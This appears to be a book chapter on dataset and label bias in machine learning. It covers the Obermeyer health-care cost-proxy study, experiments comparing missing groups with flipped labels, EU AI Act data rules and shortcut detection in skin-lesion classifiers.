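In the earlier hiring example, reviewers gave qualified people the wrong label. Here the recorded costs could all be correct, and comparing them with the bills would have turned up nothing. Most other routine checks would have been reassuring too:

| Check | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patient-years | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| Average score percentile | 52 | 50 |
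| Average annual cost | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Share of automatic selections | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| Later cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Only the last row shows the fault. A head count would not have shown a shortage of Black patients, because the sample included everyone under these contracts. Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Dividing each group's share of the automatic selections by its share of the records shows that Black patients were about 1.6 times as likely to be selected, so an auditor might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. But they were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and the higher selection rate didn't make up for that difference.

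The paper doesn't give the racial makeup of the developer's national training data. But a shortage of Black patients in that data is unlikely to be the main cause of the bias, because the researchers' own cost model, trained on this hospital's patients, put even fewer Black patients in its top group. More records with the same label would only have made the cost predictions more precise.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this case with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light absorbed by the skin. Those devices estimate the right quantity but less accurately for Black patients, probably because developers trained the underlying algorithm mostly on white ones. Counting people or comparing accuracy by group can expose that kind of fault. But no automated check can detect that a model has the wrong target, so somebody has to state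 what it should predict and then find a way to measure that.

### The counterfactual behind the 46.5%

The study's best-known finding is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation with the threshold at the 97th percentile. The researchers compared a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. (The paper prints the inequality backwards for a count of illnesses, but its description is clear.) About 29 of every 100 automatic places would move from white patients to Black patients.

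The 46.5% therefore describes automatic selection at one hospital, not the people whom doctors eventually enrolled. It also doesn't come from a better algorithm, because the simulation uses the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which would be unknown when an algorithm ranked patients. The simulation moves places only from white patients to Black patients, so a very sick white patient below the threshold never gets one. Ranking everyone by illness would probably produce a lower Black share.

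In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) aptly describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing", but they mistakenly present 46.5% as the Black share of the top group after replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When the original researchers made that replacement, the share was 26.7%.

### Access to the scores, the label and the patients' health

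Obermeyer and colleagues knew the algorithm's inputs and label as well as its scores, so they could trace the gap to the choice of cost as the label. They also needed measures of health that didn't come from the algorithm, which the hospital had. With only the claims data, they could have confirmed that the scores predicted cost, but they would have had much weaker evidence of how ill the patients were.

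The researchers did all this without contacting the developer. A hospital that buys such a tool already has the scores and its patients' records, so it could run the same test if it knew what the tool predicts. Outsiders can't repeat the original analysis because the records are confidential, but the researchers released their code and a synthetic dataset that imitates the real one.

### Training on other labels

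To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three models of their own. The models differed only in the label: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None used race. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

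| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, while the other measures moved by less than five points. But the group chosen by predicted illness accounts for less of the hospital's spending than the group chosen by predicted costs, which matters to a hospital that mainly wants to manage its largest bills.

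Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from the same score bands, and chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from those bands would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the gap. But the reduction was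 measured in chronic conditions, and the new label was designed to reflect health, so the result doesn't establish that gaps in blood pressure or kidney disease would shrink as much.

### Every available label is imperfect

UnitedHealth responded in 2019 that the researchers had found its model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. Cutting costs is one purpose of these programmes, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label reasonable. But the programmes save money by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So avoidable cost would be a better target even for a hospital that only wanted to save money.

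Measures of health are also flawed, because a chronic condition appears in the records only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows the same problem in predicting diabetes. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk in every group when the evaluation also counted diabetes found by a blood test. The errors were largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model used race as an input.

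This objection probably strengthens the original finding. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, they were even sicker than the records show, and the true gap at equal scores was larger. The objection is a more serious problem for the remedy, because a model trained on diagnoses will overlook people who never got one. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* acknowledges this and describes how one organisation addressed it. The organisation trained a model to predict high blood sugar using only patients who had taken the test, then applied it to everybody. It planned to send home testing kits to the untested people at highest risk, which would provide labels for people who had none.

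The programme itself can also distort the cost label. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) re-analysed the synthetic data and found that the error rates of cost as a proxy for illness differed substantially between enrolled patients and others. This may be because enrolled patients receive more care and so cost more. Even a perfect measure of illness wouldn't show who would benefit from the programme, since some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments.

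A developer who has only cost data can still reduce the harm. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisits the same case and finds that leaving out some inputs can make a model trained to predict cost more accurate about need and more equitable. Presumably some inputs improve the prediction of cost by revealing who has good access to care, which affects cost regardless of need.

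Some labels are still better than others. An auditor can compare the scores with several measures of need whose errors have different causes. In this study, the count of conditions and the laboratory tests mostly showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Similar results from different measures are much more convincing than a result from one measure alone.

### Practice since 2019

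In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The researchers hoped that the developer would build their improvements into a later version. But in his written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still described cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public insurance programmes require developers to state exactly what their algorithms predict, and test the predictions' accuracy on independent data.

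Audits of other tools have found similar faults. The playbook describes a study of the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every American emergency department uses to decide who needs attention first. The index relies partly on how many resources a patient will probably use, which varies with race and insurance. At one large medical centre, it was much better at detecting critical conditions in white patients than in Black patients. The playbook also warns about software that predicts missed appointments, because it can fail to distinguish patients who chose not to come from those who couldn't get there.

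Newer audit methods examine the label directly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* checks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels on a small sample. In a test on this case, AEquity used a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients to choose among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. A hospital could compare labels this way before paying for a full model, but someone would still have to propose the candidates.

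Legal pressure on American hospitals to do this is uncertain. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* describes a Biden-era rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients' care, but litigation and changes of administration have left its future unclear. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, urges hospital leaders to use their power as buyers while federal requirements narrow, and provides a pre-purchase audit checklist and sample contract clauses.

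## An experiment on seven datasets: missing people compared with biased labels

The cost label in the health-care algorithm harmed Black patients even though the hospital's records included plenty of them, while the vendors of the 2017 face classifiers probably trained on too few dark-skinned women. Comparing these cases can't establish which fault does more damage in general, because the products, tasks and people differ. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, introduced both faults into the same datasets and measured how each affected the resulting models. They found that removing people usually had little effect, while mislabelling them often had a large one.

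### Removing people and flipping labels

Five of the datasets are tables of records. Adult is the set of 1994 census records that developers use to predict high incomes. Ceccon and colleagues used it twice, once to compare women with men and once to compare unmarried people with married people. Compas records whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years. Crime describes American communities with high or low rates of violence, Folktables has census survey data on who is employed, and German lists bank loans and whether the borrower was a good risk. The other two contain medical images. NIH has chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, and Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 photographs of skin conditions.

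In each dataset, Ceccon and colleagues chose a historically disadvantaged group and altered only the training data. In one series of experiments, they removed 20%, 80% or 100% of the group's records. In the other, they kept every record but changed 20%, 80% or 100% of the group's positive labels to negative. The positive label is always the one that benefits the person, such as "good credit risk" or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. They left the test data unchanged, so a model trained without any women's records, for example, was still tested on women.

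For the tables, the researchers trained logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs), random forests (which combine many decision trees) and support vector classifiers (which draw a boundary between the classes). For the images, they used two established neural networks, DenseNet-121 and VGG16. None of the models had any correction for fairness. They trained each version ten times and averaged the results.

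The table gives the equal opportunity difference, using logistic regression for the tabular datasets. Ceccon and colleagues subtract the disadvantaged group's true positive rate from the advantaged group's, so a positive number means the model misses a larger share of real positives in the disadvantaged group. The last column shows how well the other inputs reveal a person's group.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy AUC |
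|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, Black | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, non-white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, non-white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German, 25 or younger | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
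| NIH, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | >0.99 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

On Adult, removing four-fifths of the women from the training data barely changed the gap between women and men. The gap jumped to 0.21 only when no women were left. Mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women also raised it to 0.21. On the chest X-rays, removing all the women from the training set raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06. Labelling every woman as healthy, with none removed, raised it to 0.48. The model trained on those labels found 3% of the conditions in women's X-rays and 52% of those in men's.

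Unmarried people did better once the training data left them out. The Adult dataset has a column for family role, with values like "husband", "wife" and "unmarried", which may explain both this result and the sudden jump for women, though the paper doesn't test the idea. A model trained only on men can learn that husbands earn well but has no data on wives, and one trained only on married people never learns to give unmarried people lower predictions.

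The experiment did not apply the two kinds of damage in equal amounts. Removing 80% of the women from the NIH training data still left about 2,300 X-rays of women, which may be plenty to learn from, and no real hospital records every sick woman as healthy. The fairest comparison is probably between a missing group and a group with a fifth of its positive labels wrong. In that comparison the two faults are much closer, at 0.21 each for women in Adult, and 0.06 against 0.09 for women in NIH. This is still striking, because counting the records reveals a missing group but not a group with a fifth of its positive labels wrong.

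Whether fairness is "mostly unaffected" by missing people, as the paper claims, also depends on the model and the measure. For random forests on Adult, removing all the women widened the gap from 0.10 to 0.30, while flipping a fifth of their positive labels widened it only to 0.20. Ceccon and colleagues also compared balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives that a model gets right. On the skin photographs, removing everyone with dark skin moved the balanced accuracy gap from −0.01 to 0.03, while flipping a fifth of the labels moved it to 0.01. The paper's claim holds up well when only part of a group is removed, but less well when the whole group is.

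Some of the flat results are also imprecise. The German figures varied so much between runs that a real change of about 9 percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

### When adding people makes the gap wider

Once a group is absent from the training data, its labels can't affect the model. The table therefore also bears on whether a developer should include a group when a fifth of its positive labels are wrong. In six of the eight rows, the gap is smaller when the group is left out, and in the other two it is the same.

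The paper's summary of this comparison is less one-sided. It shows a slight benefit from including women in NIH (0.03) and Black defendants in Compas (0.02). These benefits don't match the paper's other tables, and Ceccon and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest case is unmarried people in Adult, who did better when left out even if their labels were correct. So the experiment supports the claim that adding mislabelled people can do harm, but it doesn't establish how often it does.

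The earlier hiring example shows how the harm arises. Suppose 60% of B's promising applicants are qualified and reviewers mislabel a fifth of those as unqualified. Only 48% then have a positive label, so a model that can tell the groups apart rejects all of B's promising applicants. Leaving B out of the training data can prevent this. If 60% of A's promising applicants are also qualified, a model trained only on A accepts promising applicants from both groups.

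The outcome changes if the inputs don't reveal who belongs to B. With 900 promising applicants from A and 100 from B, the training data has 540 + 48 = 588 positive labels in 1,000. The model accepts all of them because A's correct labels outnumber B's wrong ones. But if the reviewers mark down half of B's qualified applicants, and the developer collects more records until B also has 900 promising applicants, the data has 540 + 270 = 810 positive labels in 1,800, or 45%. The model then rejects promising applicants from both groups. The equal opportunity difference is zero because the model rejects qualified applicants at the same rate in each group.

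Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, express this in one formula. For a person with inputs x, the chance of a positive label in the training data is

Pr(positive | x) = Σ over groups g of Pr(positive | x, g) × Pr(g | x)

If x identifies the group, Pr(g | x) is close to 1 for one group, and the model learns that group's labels, whether or not they are correct. The model learns an average over all the groups' labels if x is unrelated to the group.

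### Proxies decide who bears the harm

Ceccon and colleagues measured proxies by training a second model to predict each person's group from the main model's inputs. They scored it by AUC, the measure used in the shadow-model audits, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.9 in four of the eight cases, and these cases had the four largest gaps when all the positive labels were flipped. Compas and Folktables, both with an AUC below 0.7, had the smallest gaps.

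The pattern across the eight cases could be due to chance or some other cause, so the researchers also weakened the proxies directly. They deleted the column most strongly correlated with the group, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining columns held almost no information about the group. On both datasets shown in the paper, Adult (by sex) and Folktables, flipped labels then widened the gap less. The change was larger on Adult, which had stronger proxies to begin with. However, a deleted column may also hold useful information about the outcome, and an X-ray has no column for sex to delete.

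Bad labels can do harm even when proxies are weak. On Compas, flipping all the positive labels of Black defendants left the gap in true positive rates at 0.15, slightly below where it started, but the rates themselves fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants. The support vector classifier even predicted that every defendant would reoffend, which made its equal opportunity difference exactly zero. An auditor who looked only at that figure would have rated a useless model the fairest.

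Jones and colleagues found the same dependence in medical images. For eleven combinations of dataset and group, they changed a quarter of one group's positive labels to negative, then compared ten models trained on the altered labels with ten trained on the originals. How well a model could predict group membership from the images ranged from an AUC of 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where the AUC was below 0.9, no loss of accuracy was statistically significant. Above 0.9, models generally lost more accuracy on the mislabelled group the easier that group was to identify, while accuracy on the other group was mostly unaffected.

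The researchers also froze each finished model and retrained only its last layer to predict the person's group. Models trained on the altered labels stored more information about the group when the images contained more of it. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant pattern of this kind. Training on skewed labels apparently led the models to retain group information from the images.

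### The Data Bias Profile

Developers rarely have test data that they know to be sound. Ceccon and colleagues therefore proposed three measures that need only the dataset itself, divided at random into training and test parts. Together these make up what they call a Data Bias Profile. The first measures under-representation:

representation difference = advantaged group's share of the data − disadvantaged group's share

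Folktables, which is 89% white, has a representation difference of 0.78, while NIH, which is 54% men, has one of 0.08. But biased labels did far more damage in NIH, so a developer who ranked the two datasets by representation difference would prioritize the wrong one. Like any head count, the measure also needs a reference population.

The second measure looks for label bias. A model is trained on the data, and the auditor checks how well its scores separate positives from negatives. Write AUC(g) for the chance that a random positive from group g scores higher than a random negative from the same group, and xAUC(g, h) for the chance that a random positive from g scores higher than a random negative from h. With a for the advantaged group and d for the disadvantaged one:

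separation difference = ½ × [xAUC(a, d) − xAUC(d, a) + AUC(a) − AUC(d)]

Wrong labels should make a group's positives and negatives harder to tell apart, which lowers the figures for d and raises the separation difference. When the researchers flipped labels, the separation difference rose on nearly every dataset, though barely on Compas. But they flipped labels without regard to the other inputs, and this measure is best suited to finding that kind of error.

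Suppose instead that reviewers reject every qualified applicant from group B who went to an evening college. A flexible model can learn that rule and reproduce all the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. Every AUC in the formula is then 1, so the separation difference is zero. The measure could also miss the bias in the health-care cost label, because the algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. It can also wrongly indicate label bias when the labels are right but the task is harder for one group, or when the groups differ in their true outcomes. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

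The third measure is the proxy AUC from the experiment. A high value is a warning about what could happen, not evidence that it has. NIH had a proxy AUC of 0.998, but the gap with its original labels was only 0.01. A low value isn't reassuring either, as Compas shows, because the model used to predict the group may not have been good enough to find the proxies.

The profile did help to choose a remedy in the paper's example. It showed strong proxies in Adult (by marital status) and weak ones in Folktables. Deleting the most revealing column greatly reduced unfairness in Adult but hardly changed it in Folktables. The researchers call the profile a proof of concept and set no thresholds for acceptable values, so for now it is mainly useful for comparing datasets.

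### How far the conclusion reaches

Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased", but they explain in a footnote that they mean only that the sets are random samples of the original data. The labels in those samples could already be wrong. For example, a language-processing program extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists had overlooked disease in women, the test would count those errors as correct answers. This doesn't invalidate the comparison between models trained on original and altered data, since both were tested on the same samples. But the starting gap of 0.01 on NIH isn't good evidence that the original model was fair to women.

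The removal experiment also gives models an easier task than real life does. When the researchers took women out of the NIH data, the remaining men came from the same source as the women, and their labels were extracted in the same way. A group missing from a real dataset may also live in another country, use other hospitals or appear in photographs from other cameras. The models were small too, especially those for the tabular data, and the same numbers may not apply to much larger ones.

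Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran a finer version of the removal experiment and found that accuracy on some groups depended on having training examples from those groups. They took models trained on a mixed sample and trained them further on datasets of a fixed size, raising a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Chest X-ray models did equally well on older patients whether the further training included only older patients or none. But a skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when its further training included no pictures from that source.

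The usual rules of thumb didn't predict which groups would benefit from more examples. Adding examples didn't reliably help groups that were scarce in the first round of training, that had very uneven labels, or that the model did badly on. For instance, patients with medical support devices made up less than a fifth of the original chest X-ray data, but adding more images of them didn't help.

Alloula and colleagues found a better predictor in the starting model's internal representation. If the model represents two groups in much the same way, it can apply what it learns about one to the other; otherwise, it needs examples of each. They proved a limited version of this for a developer who retrains only the model's last layer. If the two groups' internal representations have a small total variation distance among cases with the same label (the measure used earlier to compare image generators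 with the census), changing the mix of groups can't change either group's accuracy by much.

A developer could measure this distance before paying for new data. It is different from how accurately a model can predict someone's group. Sex is almost perfectly predictable from the NIH images, but removing all the women lowered their true positive rate by only 5 points, from 0.44 to 0.39. The evidence that separation causes the effect is preliminary. Because the starting models had already seen both groups, the experiment can't show that it is safe to leave a group out from the beginning.

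### Studies in which representation seemed decisive

Other work in medical imaging has linked poor performance on a group to its scarcity in the training data. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) cites research by Larrazabal and colleagues in which models did worse on under-represented groups, but also a commercial skin-cancer model that served both sexes about equally well despite a mostly male training set. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, in all three X-ray collections examined, a network did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were scarcer in the training data. Scarcity could explain this result, but the X-rays of very young or very old patients could also be harder to read. Only an experiment that changed the number of patients in each age group could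 separate the two explanations.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that a model's performance differed between racial groups in data from the CheXpert collection, where 78.2% of people were White, 14.7% Asian and 7.1% Black. It concludes that noisy labels probably aren't a major cause, because radiologists disagreed with the majority verdict about equally often for every group. This argument works for random mistakes, but if radiologists all tend to miss the same disease in the same group, they will agree with each other and still be wrong.

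The face classifiers remain the strongest case for adding people to the training data. Their labels were presumably easy to get right, and the companies that explained their improvements mentioned broader data. Faces also differ between groups in ways that matter to the task. More examples of a group should help when its labels are accurate and its images differ in this way.

Changing the weight of existing examples doesn't always help. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, audited models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. On data from 118,971 students, all four types of model were less accurate for those eligible for free school meals or similar support, with an AUC 1.8 to 2.3 points lower. Weighting the examples to make group and label independent, as in the ImageNet arithmetic, barely changed the gap. The most accurate type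 of model also had the widest gap. Its advantage came from estimating how hard each question was, and without that feature it lost both the extra accuracy and the extra bias.

Dang and colleagues found hardly any gap between boys and girls in that dataset. In a second dataset, from a university, they found the reverse, a gap between women and men but none between richer and poorer areas. An audit that finds no bias on one platform is therefore weak evidence that another platform is unbiased.

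Missing people can also distort the audit's results. Zhioua and colleagues found that when data contain a strong disparity, a model trained on a small or unbalanced sample tends to make that disparity look smaller than it is. Measures that reflect both false positives and false negatives, such as AUC, were less prone to this than the true positive rate alone.

Ceccon and colleagues sensibly recommend using carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups first to test models and only then to train them, because such data is usually scarce. They also warn against using the results as an excuse to stop including people from these groups. An auditor who wants to know how well a model works for dark-skinned patients needs such patients in the test set, even if adding them to the training set would barely improve the model.

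### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers both faults. It requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending and medicine. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of where the system will operate and in what setting.

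The Act sets no number for "sufficiently", but it defines the reference population by the system's intended users and setting, which partly answers whom the data should represent. Counting people is not enough to comply with the article, because providers must also examine how they collected and labelled the data, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take measures against them and identify gaps. They must also state what they assume the data measure. If the rule had applied to the American health-care algorithm, its developer would have had to state that it was using cost as a proxy for need.

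Looking for these biases often requires information that European privacy law protects. Every measure in the Data Bias Profile depends on knowing each person's group. Race, health and sexual orientation, unlike sex and age, belong to the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Article 10 originally contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved that exception to a new Article 4a.

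The new article also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and both providers and users of other AI systems and models. It permits them to look for bias with sensitive data but doesn't oblige them to. The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data, secures it and controls who sees it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
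- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties could make work harder for independent auditors, who may have to ask the company to run the analysis for them. How strict the rules should be was disputed during the negotiations. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement reinstated that standard.

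Companies can already use the exception, but the duties in Article 10 don't apply yet. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. One stated reason was that the technical standards, which are supposed to give companies guidance on how to comply, were late.

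DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the standard on bias was still a draft in November 2026. Davenport's 2025 outline in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* has separate sections on reducing bias in raw data and bias in annotations, so the drafters at least distinguish missing people from wrong labels. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes a companion draft that defines measures of how representative, complete and correct a dataset is.

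A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

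## Skin-lesion classifiers: what looking inside the model adds

Skin-lesion classifiers sort pictures of moles and other marks into classes such as benign and malignant. The best are now nearly as accurate as specialists. HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* describes a study of 1,117 cases in which a modern model reached 72.2% accuracy and expert dermatologists reached 74.2%.

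Researchers often train skin-lesion classifiers on the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). One collection in the archive, SONIC, consists of benign lesions photographed with coloured calibration patches beside them. A model trained on these images can learn to associate a green patch with a benign lesion and make little use of the skin's appearance. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model could then classify a melanoma as benign because there is a patch next to it.

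Counting how many images are benign or malignant, or how many patients are women, old or dark-skinned, won't reveal this fault, because those counts don't cover what else is in the pictures. An output audit can also miss it if the test images come from the same archive. The patches are associated with benign lesions there too, so the shortcut gives correct answers and improves the model's score.

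Skin-lesion classifiers can also rely on shortcuts other than patches. Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes an audit of melanoma classifiers in which hair or pink skin around the lesion influenced the output of at least one classifier. Dermatologists wouldn't normally consider either relevant, and pinkness may only reflect the lighting. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, another model learned to associate marks clinicians had made on the skin with cancer, and produced 40% more false positives on images with those marks.

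### Screening the attributes that someone recorded

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built G-AUDIT, a tool for finding possible shortcuts in a medical dataset before anyone trains a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its journal publication in July 2026. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), found nearly imperceptible artefacts in medical images.

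G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. With A for the attribute, Y for the diagnosis and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

The published figures correct for chance and use a scale on which 1 means that knowing the attribute is enough to know the diagnosis. Detectability measures how well a neural network can predict the attribute from the image alone. A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if it can detect the attribute and the attribute helps predict the diagnosis.

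Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 training images:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size are probably proxies for the clinic or the camera. The team had resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred the original size from traces left in the picture. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of a dataset that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic, each with its own cameras. A model trained on it may learn to recognise the cancer clinic's camera, or the rulers that its staff place beside tumours, and neither would help it classify a patient's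 smartphone photo.

If half the lesions were malignant, a utility of 0.05 would correspond to a mark that matches the diagnosis in about 63% of images, compared with 50% by chance. To see how much harm such a weak link could do, Drenkow and colleagues trained a classifier on images with an artificial mark added, then tested it on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. At the utilities measured in ISIC 2019, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because a real attribute is harder to detect than the artificial mark and its link to the diagnosis rarely reverses so completely.

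The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour doesn't help predict the diagnosis in these images. The dataset could still be unfair to dark-skinned patients, because a model could do badly on dark skin for lack of examples. A harmless-looking attribute can also be a proxy for a group. When the researchers tested G-AUDIT on doctors' notes, clinical specialty was a likelier shortcut than race or sex in two of three tasks. But specialty was linked to both, since all the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were female and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black.

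G-AUDIT can rank only the attributes in the records, and the ISIC 2019 records the team used have no column for coloured patches. Someone with medical knowledge must also interpret the ranking, because an attribute such as age can be a legitimate clue to cancer.

### Finding concepts that nobody recorded

An auditor who has never heard of the patches needs a way to list what the images contain. Researchers call these items concepts, meaning recurring visual patterns that a person can recognise, such as hair, a beach or a green circle. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that helped to sort the descriptions of people in LAION-400M. Researchers had already used such networks to interpret language models.

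The process begins with CLIP, which divides an image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, z. The autoencoder rewrites z as a much longer list, f(z), in which most of the entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild z from it. Training reduces

‖z − rebuilt z‖² + λ × ‖f(z)‖₁

where the first term is the rebuilding error and the second penalises large entries in f(z). (The paper prints the penalty on z, but training can't change z, so the formula here follows the paper's description.) Because the autoencoder must make do with a few non-zero entries at a time, each entry tends to represent one concept. Choi and Lim then collect the images in which an entry is largest and have GPT-4o write a short description of what they share.

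Next, they separate the concepts that define a class from those that only accompany it. CLIP scores how well the class name fits the whole image, the image with the concept blacked out, and the image with everything except the concept blacked out:

necessity = average of (score for the whole image ÷ score without the concept)

sufficiency = average of (score with only the concept ÷ score for the whole image)

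alignment = (necessity + sufficiency) / 2

Concepts with unusually high alignment for the class are target concepts, and the rest are context concepts. A context concept is a bias concept if its average activation in the class's images is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts. For ImageNet's leatherback turtles, the shell is a target concept and an underwater background is a context concept. The beach, which appears in about 75% of the images, is a bias concept.

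Choi and Lim's main test used datasets with a known bias. In Waterbirds, for instance, researchers had pasted pictures of birds onto other backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared on water. For each suspected bias, Choi and Lim retrieved the ten images with the strongest activation and counted how many contained the feature. The share was 100% on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the same as for earlier methods. On the harder NICO++ dataset it was 73–74%, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method.

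ConceptScope also found biases that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, pictures of necklaces often include mannequins, and the "bridegroom" class is linked to East Asian settings. Across 34 image classifiers, accuracy was highest on test images in which both the target and bias concepts were strong, and lowest where both were weak.

Choi and Lim did not test the method on skin lesions. They recommend training the autoencoder on medical images first, perhaps with a more suitable model than CLIP. The alignment score relies on CLIP to link a class name to the visual features of that class. CLIP can link "sea turtle" to a shell, but it may be poor at linking "benign mole" to the features that make a mole benign. The bias rule compares concepts within a class, and doesn't check whether a concept is more common in one class than in another. Hair could therefore count as bias for both benign and malignant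 lesions, even if it was equally common in both and couldn't help a model tell them apart.

The method uses CLIP's activations rather than the classifier's, so it audits the data. It can show that patches are associated with benign lesions, but not whether a particular hospital's classifier relies on them.

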